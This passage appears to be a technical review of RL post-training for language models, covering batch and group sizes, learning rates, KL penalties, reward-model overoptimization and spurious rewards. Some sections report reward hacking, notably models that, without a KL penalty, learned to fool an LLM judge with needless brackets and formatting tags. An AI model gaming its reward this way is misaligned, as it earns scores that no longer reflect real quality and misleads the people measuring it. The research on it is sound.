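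The results do not establish the exponent precisely. Neighbouring rates in the 8,192-rollout test differ by a factor of 2.8, so the best one could easily be 2e-6 or 5e-6, which would correspond to exponents of 0.33 and 0.77. The test also used only problems that the original model solved 30% to 60% of the time. On the *IsoCompute Playbook* project page, the researchers say they expect the rule to apply at other difficulties, because gradient noise should govern the relationship in the same way. This is plausible, but rare successes on hard problems could make the noise much less regular.

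Sources differ on whether to measure batch size in problems or rollouts when setting the learning rate. Thinking Machines' user guide *RL Hyperparameters* recommends scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which it defines as the number of problems. Li and colleagues found that the total number of rollouts was the relevant quantity, at least for group sizes of 8 and 16. Cheng, Xie and colleagues kept the number of prompts at 128 while raising the group size from 8 to 64. Taken literally, the Thinking Machines rule would leave the learning rate unchanged in this case, which was the slower option in their test.

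### Other settings that depend on batch size

The learning-rate schedule may also need to change with batch size. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that constant schedules caused immediate collapse in GRPO training at a batch size of 64, although earlier work had found them stable with large batches. Warming up the learning rate over the first 10% of training, then gradually lowering it to 15% of its peak, prevented the collapse. Since the collapse was immediate, the warmup may have mattered more than the later decline. Teams should be cautious about using a schedule chosen at one batch size for training at another.

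Batch size can even change which algorithm performs better. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO on control tasks, mathematics and agents that operate a computer terminal. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and 4,096. For the terminal agents, PPO led by as much as 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, but the methods finished within 0.6 points at 2,048. PPO's critic can reduce the noise in each update, which helps most when the batch is too small to average it out. If PPO relies heavily on the critic's predictions as training targets, a larger batch doesn't remove the errors in those predictions. An advantage measured at a single batch size may therefore not hold at others.

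### Cheaper searches

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose making tuning more efficient by trying settings on a smaller version of the target model, stopping unpromising trials early and reusing saved checkpoints to avoid repeating computation. They report that each trial is up to 14.9 times as efficient as with existing tuning methods, and that in most cases their method finds settings that give better accuracy for the same search time.

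A 14.9-fold saving would cut a 60-run search at ScaleRL's scale from 960,000 GPU-hours to about 64,000, the equivalent of four full runs. That would make tuning possible in many more studies, although 14.9 is the best case and the baseline methods may already use less compute than running every trial in full.

The savings depend on small models and short runs predicting what works at full scale. ScaleRL's batch sizes show how such predictions can fail. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curves give pass rates of about 0.52 for a batch of 768 and 0.35 for a batch of 2,048, again assuming a starting pass rate of 0.30. An early-stopping rule based on the score would almost certainly discard the larger batch, even though it leads by the end of the long run. Such a search is better for finding settings that learn quickly and stay stable than for choosing between settings with different ceilings.

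## Rollouts per problem and the difficulty of the training prompts

A batch of 8,192 rollouts can hold 1,024 problems with 8 rollouts each, or 32 problems with 256 rollouts each. In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues studied how the best split changes with the compute budget and the difficulty of the problems. Their experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours.

### A budget in three parts

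They measure compute in rollouts:

C = B_p × n × M

Here B_p is the number of problems per batch, n the group size (rollouts per problem) and M the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of 1,024,000 rollouts allows 4,000 updates at a group size of 8, 500 at 64, and about 62 at 512. On a set of 6,000 problems, the run with a group size of 8 goes through the whole set 21 times, while the run with a group size of 512 covers only a third of it.

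The researchers count rollouts because nobody knows before training how long the answers will be. Counting tokens instead gave nearly the same relation between compute and the best group size. The slope was slightly shallower because the models trained with the most compute wrote longer answers.

### The Easy and Hard sets

The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted problems from the mathematics dataset Guru-Math 16 times each. The Easy set contains 6,000 problems that it solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, and the Hard set contains 5,000 that it solved at most once (0% to 6.25% of attempts). Each set has 300 validation problems of the same difficulty.

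Difficulty here depends on the model as well as the problem, so a stronger model would sort the same problems differently. Sixteen attempts per problem also give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a 51% chance of qualifying as Hard, so the Hard set probably mixes problems the model can't solve with some that are well within its ability.

The two sets also had different training recipes. Easy runs used a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and Hard runs used neither. The largest batch was 65,536 rollouts for Easy and 16,384 for Hard. Cheng and colleagues report on the project page that the Easy results held without the penalty and the bonus, so these two terms are less likely to have caused the differences between the sets.

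### Building the frontier

The grid covers 32 to 1,024 problems per batch and group sizes from 8 to 2,048, in powers of two. The batch limits leave 39 possible combinations for Easy and 27 for Hard.

For the main analysis, Cheng and colleagues hold the number of problems per batch fixed and compare group sizes. They divide the validation score into narrow bins, for example half a percentage point wide, and keep a checkpoint only if it reaches a higher bin than every earlier checkpoint. If the scores in a run are 50.0%, 51.2%, 50.8% and 52.1%, they drop the third checkpoint, because the second scored higher with less compute.

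They then fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each group size. At each compute budget C, the highest curve defines the frontier, and its group size is the best one, n*(C). Finally, they fit another S-shaped curve to log n* as a function of log C.

Keeping only record-breaking points favours lucky evaluations, because a lucky score can set a record that later, equally good checkpoints fail to beat. With four attempts at each of 300 problems, a validation score has a standard error of up to 1.4 percentage points, nearly three times the width of a bin. The researchers also fitted all the points and got the same curve with more noise, so this bias probably has little effect on the best group size.

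### Larger groups at larger budgets

On both the Easy and Hard sets, runs with small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with larger groups started more slowly and kept improving for longer. The best group size therefore rose with compute. With 32 problems per batch, it stopped rising at 512 rollouts per problem on the Easy set and 128 on the Hard set. Larger groups, up to 2,048, never beat 512 on Easy, and groups of 512 ended with lower scores than groups of 128 on Hard.

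A short run on Easy would therefore favour groups of 8 over groups of 512, just as short runs favoured ScaleRL's smaller batches.

The plateau may partly reflect a limit on the total batch size. With 32 problems, a group size of 512 gives a batch of 16,384 rollouts, the size at which learning per rollout began to fall in the Tencent GRPO runs. The best group size also levelled off earlier when batches contained more problems, which is consistent with a limit on the total. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their cap on batch size may explain this, but leave the question open. On the Hard set with 1,024 problems per batch, the cap allows groups of at most 16.

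The learning rate adds to the uncertainty because the researchers had checked their square-root rule only up to 8,192 rollouts. A batch of 65,536 could need a different rate than the rule gives, and a poorly chosen rate would make the largest groups look worse than they are.

Total batch size can't be the whole explanation, though. On Easy, changing the group size with 32 problems per batch moved the validation score by 9.2%, while changing the number of problems with 16 rollouts each moved it by only 1.9%. Both changes alter the total batch over a wide range, so the number of rollouts per problem must matter in its own right. On Hard, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%, which are too close to support a firm ranking. (The project page gives 3.8% instead of 3.1%.)

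### How often a group carries a learning signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40.1% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 96.2% | Nearly 100% |
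| 40% | 98.3% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

At a pass rate of 40%, a group of 8 rollouts almost always contains both correct and incorrect ones. At a pass rate of 1%, more than 90% of groups of 8 are useless because they contain no correct rollout, compared with about half of groups of 64.

This seems to favour large groups on hard problems, yet the Hard set levelled off at a smaller group size. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use much of the budget on problems the model still fails to solve. Smaller groups allow more updates, which can improve the model on problems it already solves some of the time.

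The table supports this explanation. Increasing the number of rollouts from 64 to 512 makes almost no difference for a problem with a 5% pass rate, and for a problem with a 0.1% pass rate, every rollout still fails in most groups. The increase also reduces the number of updates by seven eighths.

Large groups don't produce more successes for the same compute either. At a pass rate of 1%, 64 rollouts produce an average of 0.64 correct answers, whether they form one group or eight. Splitting them into eight groups gives an average of 0.62 groups with a signal, compared with 0.47 for a single group. The benefit of large groups must therefore come from how the model learns from the rollouts, at least until training changes the pass rate.

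As pass rates on the Easy set rise during training, more groups contain only correct answers. Once the model solves a problem 99% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of 8 contain a mistake to learn from, compared with 47.4% of groups of 64. The share of useful groups therefore changes during a run, even if the problems and the group size stay the same.

### Why larger groups win at all

Theory suggests that a team should prefer more updates to larger groups. For a single problem, with a separate adjustable score for each possible answer, the remaining error after t updates is at most about

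a / (n × t) + b / t

where a and b are constants and b is much smaller. Using eight times as many rollouts and an eighth of the updates leaves the first term unchanged but makes the second eight times larger.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch with their results to interference between problems, similar to the interference between skills proposed for Craftax. They compared pass rates on the training problems at equal compute, after 16 passes through the Easy set with groups of 8 and one pass with groups of 128. In both runs, some problems with initial pass rates of 30% to 60% ended with no successes. Progress was less even with groups of 8, which left more problems with very low or very high pass rates.

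The failures in groups of 128 are convincing evidence of interference, since a problem with a true pass rate of 5% would fail all 128 attempts only about once in 700 groups. The comparison between group sizes is less convincing if the pass rates come from the training rollouts. A problem with a true pass rate of 30% fails all 8 attempts 6% of the time, so groups of 8 would show more pass rates of zero even if the two models were equally good. Measuring both models with the same number of fresh attempts would avoid this bias.

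Larger groups may also help by making the group average in GRPO's advantages more accurate. To test this, the researchers compared groups of 64 and 256 with a third version that generated 256 rollouts to calculate the average but trained on a random 64 of them. Training on all 256 worked best. The January 2026 project page reports that the third version beat ordinary groups of 64, while the March paper describes the two as about equal.

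A more accurate average therefore has at most a modest effect. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to broader exploration, but training on 256 rollouts also makes the update less noisy, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

The advantage of large groups also appeared with PPO and CISPO, although the researchers did little retuning for either. With PPO, larger groups did better at equal compute on the Hard set, while the differences between large groups were smaller on the Easy set. The researchers tested CISPO only on the Easy set, where moderate to large groups did well as compute grew.

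### Three measures of success

Two models with the same average pass rate can differ greatly. One might always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, while the other solves every problem half the time.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of four attempts correct | 50% | 94% |
| All four attempts correct | 50% | 6% |

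The second measure, best@4, shows how many problems a model can solve at all. The third, worst@4, shows how many it solves reliably.

The best group size depends on the measure. On the Easy problems, it was larger for worst@4, which measures reliability, than for best@4. The model could already solve most of these problems occasionally, so the remaining improvement was in solving them consistently. On the Hard problems, best@4 improved with larger groups, while worst@4 levelled off at smaller ones.

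The measures diverged most clearly on problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. Larger groups kept increasing the share of problems with at least one success in four attempts, but reliability peaked at 64 rollouts per problem and was lower at 256. The average score also fell beyond a certain group size. The same runs can therefore support opposite conclusions about group size, depending on the measure used.

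### What moves the plateau

The plateau values come from several combinations of model and problem set:

| Starting model | Problem set | Best group size at high compute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Easy, 6,000 problems | 512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Easy, 500 problems | 256 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hard, 5,000 problems | 128 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Its own Easy set | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own Easy set | 16 |

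With only 500 problems, the model overfit. Validation scores got worse as training continued, and groups of 512 rollouts never reached the frontier. At 32 problems per batch, the model saw all 500 problems every 16 updates, compared with every 188 updates for the full set. Cheng and colleagues found that smaller groups often gave higher training rewards for the same compute without improving validation scores, so tuning group size on training reward could lead to the wrong choice.

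Overfitting may also explain the low plateaus for Qwen3 and Llama. At 128 rollouts per problem, their Easy validation scores leveled off or fell while training reward kept rising. Each model had its own Easy set, chosen to give starting pass rates of 30% to 60%. The best group sizes still differed despite the matched pass rates, so the average difficulty of the problems is not enough to choose a group size. Using the Qwen2.5 value of 512 for Llama would make the group 32 times too large.

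Another experiment compared groups of 8 and 64 rollouts on mixtures of 5,000 problems. The larger groups again did better at high compute on most validation sets. The exception was a set of very easy problems, where neither more rollouts nor more updates made much difference.

The mix of problem difficulties had a large effect. Training only on problems the model had never solved made it much worse at easier ones. Replacing half of them with Easy problems prevented most of this loss and lowered the score on hard problems by about 2%. Replacing half of those Easy problems with very easy ones lowered scores on Easy and hard problems without improving scores on the very easy ones. A scaling curve fitted to one validation set could therefore show steady improvement while the model gets worse on another.

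### ScaleRL's test at a fixed batch size

Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per prompt hardly matters. They tried 8, 16, 24 and 32, and adjusted the number of prompts to keep the batch at 768 rollouts. The last column below gives the pass rate at 16,000 GPU-hours, calculated from their coefficients and assuming a starting pass rate of 0.30.

| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts per batch | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A | Pass rate at 16,000 GPU-hours |
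|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 48 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 32 | 3,054 | 2.22 | 0.590 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 24 | 2,936 | 2.07 | 0.595 | 0.59 |

The ceilings differ by at most 0.025, less than the 0.04 needed to tell two single runs apart. They show no trend with group size, though a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

This result conflicts less with the *IsoCompute Playbook* than it seems. In that study's main comparison, larger groups also made the whole batch larger, whereas in the ScaleRL comparison they reduced the number of prompts. ScaleRL also tested a narrow range of group sizes, with the largest only four times the smallest.

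Cheng and colleagues also ran fixed-batch tests, but with batches of 4,096 to 16,384 rollouts. On Easy, with a batch of 8,192, short runs did best with many problems and small groups, while long runs did best with fewer problems and larger groups. In 50 updates, a batch with 256 rollouts per problem can cover at most 1,600 of the 6,000 problems, while a batch with 8 rollouts per problem can go through the whole set eight times. On Hard, the best group size rose and fell irregularly with the number of updates. Khatri and colleagues expect that clearer differences might appear with batches of 2,000 or more.

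A lack of training compute is a less likely explanation. A ScaleRL run of 16,000 GPU-hours generates roughly 8 million rollouts, enough for 500 updates with 32 problems and 512 rollouts per problem. If more compute always favoured larger groups, the ScaleRL runs should have shown some advantage for 32 rollouts per problem over 8. The small batch may have cancelled that advantage, because groups of 32 left only 24 problems in each update.

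The prompt mix may also contribute. Khatri and colleagues trained on a broad set of problems with a model that could already reason well. ScaleRL also removes problems that reach a 90% pass rate, which takes away one advantage of larger groups. At that rate, 43% of groups of 8 are entirely correct and give no signal, compared with 3% of groups of 32. But larger groups still performed better on most of the *IsoCompute Playbook* mixtures, so a varied prompt set does not by itself make group size irrelevant.

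A useful experiment would be to train the ScaleRL model with a batch size of 8,192 and compare 8 and 256 rollouts per prompt on separate subsets of easy and hard prompts. Until then, 16 rollouts is a reasonable choice at a batch size of 768, but it may not be best for a batch ten times larger.

### Dividing compute between rollouts, updates and rewards

Counting only rollouts works if the compute used to train on each one stays roughly the same. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) instead divide total compute into generating rollouts, updating the model and calculating rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO and LoRA, and tracked the share of compute used for updates.

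For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best observed share of compute used for updates was about 72% when simple rules calculated the reward and about 44% when a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning steps. Nearly all of this difference comes from how Wilhelm and Kao count compute. Their formula counts 3 units per rollout without the reward model and 10 with it, so adding the reward model would lower a run's share from 72% to about 44% even if the training itself were identical. They also warn against concluding that such rewards require less learning.

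The evidence for a best split is weak. The experiments changed the split by varying the LoRA rank and the number of updates together, and the rank also affects how much an adapter can learn and its best learning rate. In cross-validation on the first set of experiments, a constant predicted reward better than any formula that used the split.

The best run also depended on the evaluation. The longest training runs often had the highest accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while runs of intermediate length scored highest when a model judged the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy was based on only 500 problems, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the differences between reward types (69.8% to 71.4%) are inconclusive.

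All these runs used two rollouts per problem. With a right-or-wrong reward, the pair gives a training signal only when exactly one answer is correct, which happens 48% of the time at a pass rate of 40% and 2% of the time at 1%. Larger groups would give a signal more often each time a problem is sampled, and could change how much compute should go to rollouts.

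## KL penalties and the scaling of reward

Cheng and colleagues used a KL penalty on their Easy problems but not on their Hard ones, and other groups also differ on whether to use one. In theory the penalty caps the pass rate, but at commonly used coefficients the cap is so close to 100% that it should hardly matter.

### The best pass rate under a penalty

The penalized objective is

average reward − β × KL

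KL is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers, where π is the probability the trained model gives an answer and π_ref is the reference model's probability for it. The best possible model under this objective is the reference model reweighted by reward:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(reward/β)

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, gives a short proof for a finite group of sampled answers. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, every correct answer's probability grows by the same factor, e^(1/β), before rescaling. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, the correct answers have a total weight of p e^(1/β) and the wrong ones 1 − p. The best attainable pass rate is therefore

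p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

| β | Reference solves 0.1% | Reference solves 1% | Reference solves 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 7% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 60% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| 0.04 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

*DeepSeekMath* used a KL coefficient of 0.04. At that value, even a problem that the reference model solves once in a billion attempts could reach a pass rate of 98.6%.

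Raising the pass rate from 1% to 100% requires a KL of only ln(100), or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.5, the penalty for this is 2.3 units of reward and the gain is 0.99, so the model that maximizes the penalized reward has a pass rate well below 100%. At β = 0.04, the penalty is only 0.18.

If a small coefficient lowers a measured score by several points, the cause must therefore be mainly in the training process. The formula assumes that training can reweight whole answers freely. In practice, training changes weights that all of a model's answers share, and the model also drifts in ways unrelated to correctness, such as its choice of words. If an answer has 10,000 tokens and the drift averages 0.01 nats per token, the total is 100 nats, more than 20 times what the ideal model requires. The penalty is 4 at β = 0.04, which is larger than the reward, but only 0.1 at β = 0.001.

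### How GRPO changes the coefficient

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying β by that standard deviation. For a 0/1 reward and a current pass rate q, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which never exceeds 0.5. Normalization therefore at least halves the effective β, and at a pass rate of 1% it cuts it to a tenth.

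Normalizing advantages can have a large effect when β is high. With β = 0.5 and a starting pass rate of 1%, it raises the pass rate at which reward and penalty balance from 7% to about 38%, assuming groups large enough to measure the standard deviation accurately. A coefficient from a paper that normalizes advantages therefore has a different effect in a recipe that doesn't.

Kaddour's own method builds the reweighted distribution over each group of answers and trains the model to match it. If one answer in ten is correct, standardizing the scores puts it 3.3 units above the rest, so reweighting with a coefficient of 1 multiplies its odds by 28. With raw scores, the factor would be only 2.7.

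GRPO's penalty also differs slightly from the one in the formula. Wang and colleagues give its contribution to a token's coefficient as β(π_ref/π − 1). In the simplest case, where the model makes a single choice between a right and a wrong answer, training with normalized advantages then settles where

√(q(1 − q)) = β(q − p)

For β = 0.04 and p = 0.01, q is 99.8%. This ceiling is slightly lower than the textbook formula gives, but still far too high to explain a visible plateau.

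### Overoptimizing a reward model

The best-known scaling curves involving KL come from training against a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Training for too long can produce answers that score well but that people would not prefer. Researchers call this overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI with a large reward model standing in for people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. Its preferences served as training data for smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which followed

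R = d (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The gold score rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. It is back at its starting level once the KL is e², or 7.4, times its value at the peak. With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 when the KL is 20 and returns to zero when it is 148. A saturating curve fitted to the rising part would miss the decline completely.

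Larger proxy models had a lower b and almost the same a, so the gold score reached a higher peak at a larger KL. A larger language model gained less from training, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Reweighting the answers by exp(reward/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), so doubling it takes four times the KL.

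Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit set by the amount of preference data. In their model the gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2fM)))

where K is the allowed KL, M the number of comparisons and f the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and an assumed f of 1%, the logarithm is 8.7, so allowing more than 8.7 nats of KL doesn't raise the limit. Ten times the data raises it by only 12%. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. But those experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they can't show what happens during reinforcement learning.

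### A penalty that resembles early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its start, as measured by KL. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, much like stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at the same KL but did not measurably improve the gold score.

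The KL penalty can change the apparent ceiling of a scaling curve without changing the underlying relationship between gold score and KL. In the invented example, penalties that hold the KL at 9, 20 and 60 give final gold scores of 1.68, 1.79 and 1.40. The runs seem to have three different ceilings when plotted against compute, but they all lie on one curve when plotted against KL.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default settings for PPO, whose clipping limits each update and so slows the drift from the starting model even when the explicit KL penalty is zero. An explicit penalty could have a larger effect with different clipping or a different learning rate.

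*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the same optimum, rearranged as

reward = β ln(π/π_ref) + constant

where the constant depends only on the prompt. The language model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of a reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the 2022 formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well, though, so the results support the rise and fall more than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not remove overoptimization.

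### Resetting the reference model

A team can also keep the penalty and periodically replace the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. Each round then starts from the previous round's result and can multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) again. With β = 0.5 and a starting pass rate of 1%, the highest possible pass rate is 7% after one round, 36% after two, 80% after three and 97% after four. In theory, k rounds give the same result as one round with a coefficient of β/k, so with repeated resets the penalty slows the rise in pass rate instead of capping it.

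In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two approaches are equivalent. They trained models with GRPO to summarize Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

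| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, none of the six fixed KL coefficients tested, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the resets. A coefficient of 0.3 with resets every 200 steps should be equivalent to a fixed coefficient of 0.06 after five rounds. At around step 1,200, the two had similar proxy scores, but the gold score was much higher with resets. Gradually lowering the coefficient without resets recovered only part of the benefit.

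So true reward depends on the path training takes, as well as on the final balance between reward and penalty. Ackermann and colleagues think that long rounds let the model settle where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. In their Pythia run, the gradient size, the sensitivity to small weight changes and the reward model's error all fell together late in each round. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Resets also need many more gradient steps, so part of the gain requires extra compute.

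A second experiment, on general instructions, casts doubt on the comparison with early stopping. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early based on its training win rate and tuned the coefficient at each model size.

| Qwen2.5 model | No penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
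| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Unpenalized runs that were stopped early finished 4 to 9 points behind the penalized runs, which suggests that the penalty does more than stop training early. The size of the gap is uncertain because repeating the whole pipeline at 1.5 billion parameters with the KL penalty gave win rates between 25.1% and 38.5%. Resets also no longer had a consistent advantage, so their large gains on summaries may not carry over to other tasks.

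### Penalties with checked answers

Automatic checks of maths answers are harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less reason to keep the trained model near the starting model. ScaleRL and DAPO use no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 as other recipes without one, while Kimi K2 uses the penalty for stability.

ProRL, a recipe for unusually long runs, also keeps the penalty but resets the reference model. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers added the resets because ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps, once the accumulated KL outweighs the reward. The ideal optimum does not explain such a stall when the coefficient is small, but drift spread over thousands of tokens could cause one.

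The regular resets in *DeepSeek-R1* divided training into 26 rounds. If each round ran to its optimum, the KL coefficient of 0.001 would end up equivalent to about 0.00004. A penalty that weak cannot plausibly have determined the model's final accuracy.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that when the researchers extended their first run without a reset, the score on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. In other cases, progress stopped and the KL spiked. They then reset both the reference model and the optimizer's stored averages, which restored stable training. Because they reset the two together, either could have been responsible for the recovery. A curve fitted before the drop would have described a run that could not continue under its original settings.

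Ackermann and colleagues doubt that an overly strong penalty explains the benefit of resets, because a smaller coefficient should then work equally well. But their evidence comes from summaries scored by a reward model, so the original explanation may still be right for long, automatically checked answers.

They also compared training with and without a fixed penalty on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With rule-based rewards, the penalty lowered the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way (72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it).

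The small model's 8-point loss must come from slower or less effective training, because the theoretical ceiling is too high to explain it. The model started at 3.0% accuracy, β was 0.05, and a correct answer earned a reward of up to 2, so the formula puts the ceiling at practically 100%. Tuning may account for some of the loss, because the researchers did not tune β for this task and mention trying a second learning rate only for the unpenalized runs and for an alternative to the KL penalty.

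When another language model judged the answers instead, the larger model ended at 55.5% with the penalty and 1.9% without it. Without the penalty, models learned to fool the judge, for example by adding needless brackets and new formatting tags. Whether a penalty helps therefore depends heavily on how easily a model can exploit the reward.

A penalty can also help when the reward is exact but success is rare. Kaddour trained a tiny transformer to reverse a sequence of seven binary tokens, rewarding it only when the whole answer was right. Random guessing succeeds once in 128 attempts, so about 94% of groups of 8 would contain no success. GRPO's final error was 14.5% with a KL penalty and 66.6% without it. The model can't exploit an exact reward, so the penalty must have helped by stabilizing training. Because the model is so small, the result is weak evidence about large reasoning models.

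### KL and entropy on easy and hard prompts

The *IsoCompute Playbook* reports a test in which the combined effect of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus depended on prompt difficulty. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 256 problems per batch and 16 rollouts per problem, and switched the two terms on or off together. On the Easy set, every version improved steadily, and the one with both terms earned the highest reward. On the Hard set, the two terms made training unstable, and removing them gave the most stable runs.

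The entropy bonus is the more likely cause. It counteracts the model's tendency to become too certain too early on easy problems, but on hard problems training already pushes the model towards more varied answers as it searches for rare successes. Cheng and colleagues report that an entropy bonus alone often makes entropy and answer length explode on hard problems, and a KL penalty can delay or prevent this.

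The entropy and KL terms make the problem worse because they still change the model when all the rollouts for a prompt fail. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens in 85% of groups of 16. Dropping both terms for these groups reduced the worst instability but did not always remove it, since the terms still apply to groups with a rare success.

Cheng and colleagues also say that a KL penalty on its own usually restricts exploration too much and that runs can work just as well without it. The reported test can't confirm this, because it has no version with only the KL penalty or only the entropy bonus.

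### The missing comparison of ceilings

None of these experiments fits a saturating curve to long, matched runs with and without a KL penalty. The final accuracies on GSM8K were each measured at a single point in training, so a lower accuracy could mean either a lower ceiling or slower progress toward the same ceiling. None of ScaleRL's leave-one-out runs added a KL penalty.

A direct test would train ScaleRL with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.04 and a fixed reference model, tuning the learning rate for each. A fourth run would use 0.04 and reset the reference model periodically, without resetting the optimizer's averages. If accumulated drift limits training, reward should level off early in the run with 0.04 and a fixed reference, and the resets should recover most of the lost reward. If the penalty only slows learning, all four runs should approach similar ceilings with different values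 of C_mid. At 16,000 GPU-hours each, the four runs would take 64,000 GPU-hours, excluding tuning, and confirming a difference in ceilings below about 0.04 would require repeated runs.

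## Base-model choice and the gains credited to reinforcement learning

On GSM8K, a KL penalty hurt the smaller of two models and hardly affected the larger one. The starting model can change the apparent effect of a hyperparameter. It can also account for much of the improvement during training, so a researcher who trains only one model may credit the algorithm with a gain that even a meaningless reward would have produced.

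### Rewards unrelated to the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. These are the gains after 300 steps on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems:

| Reward given for | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Correct answers, one training problem only | 26.0 |
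| Answers that match a wrong solution | 24.1 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Correct format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% as much gain as correct rewards. A saturating curve might fit the random-reward run well, but we could not infer anything about the value of the reward from the curve's ceiling.

The effect of random rewards depends heavily on the model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained with them. Shao and colleagues conclude that large gains on Qwen do not necessarily reflect a real improvement in capability, and that researchers should test a method on several kinds of model.

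### How clipping could favour old habits

A random reward should not favour any answer on average. If a coin flip gives each rollout an advantage of +1 or −1, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while the ratio ρ stays within the clipping bounds. Clipping removes the upward push when ρ is above the upper bound and the downward push when ρ is below the lower bound.

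An unlikely token's probability can cross either clipping bound. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.90 has a lower bound of 0.72 and an upper bound of 1.08. Its probability can fall below the lower bound but can't reach the upper one, so clipping can only push this token's probability up.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the random-reward gains to this bias, which amplifies behaviour that the model already favoured after pretraining. In Qwen2.5-Math, this behaviour is code-style reasoning, which works well on these problems. A model that favoured less useful behaviour would gain nothing from the amplification.

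If this explanation is right, the gain depends on the clipping bound and on the number of updates per round of sampling. With a single update per round, as in *DeepSeekMath*, clipping never takes effect, so it adds no bias.

### Contamination and later replies

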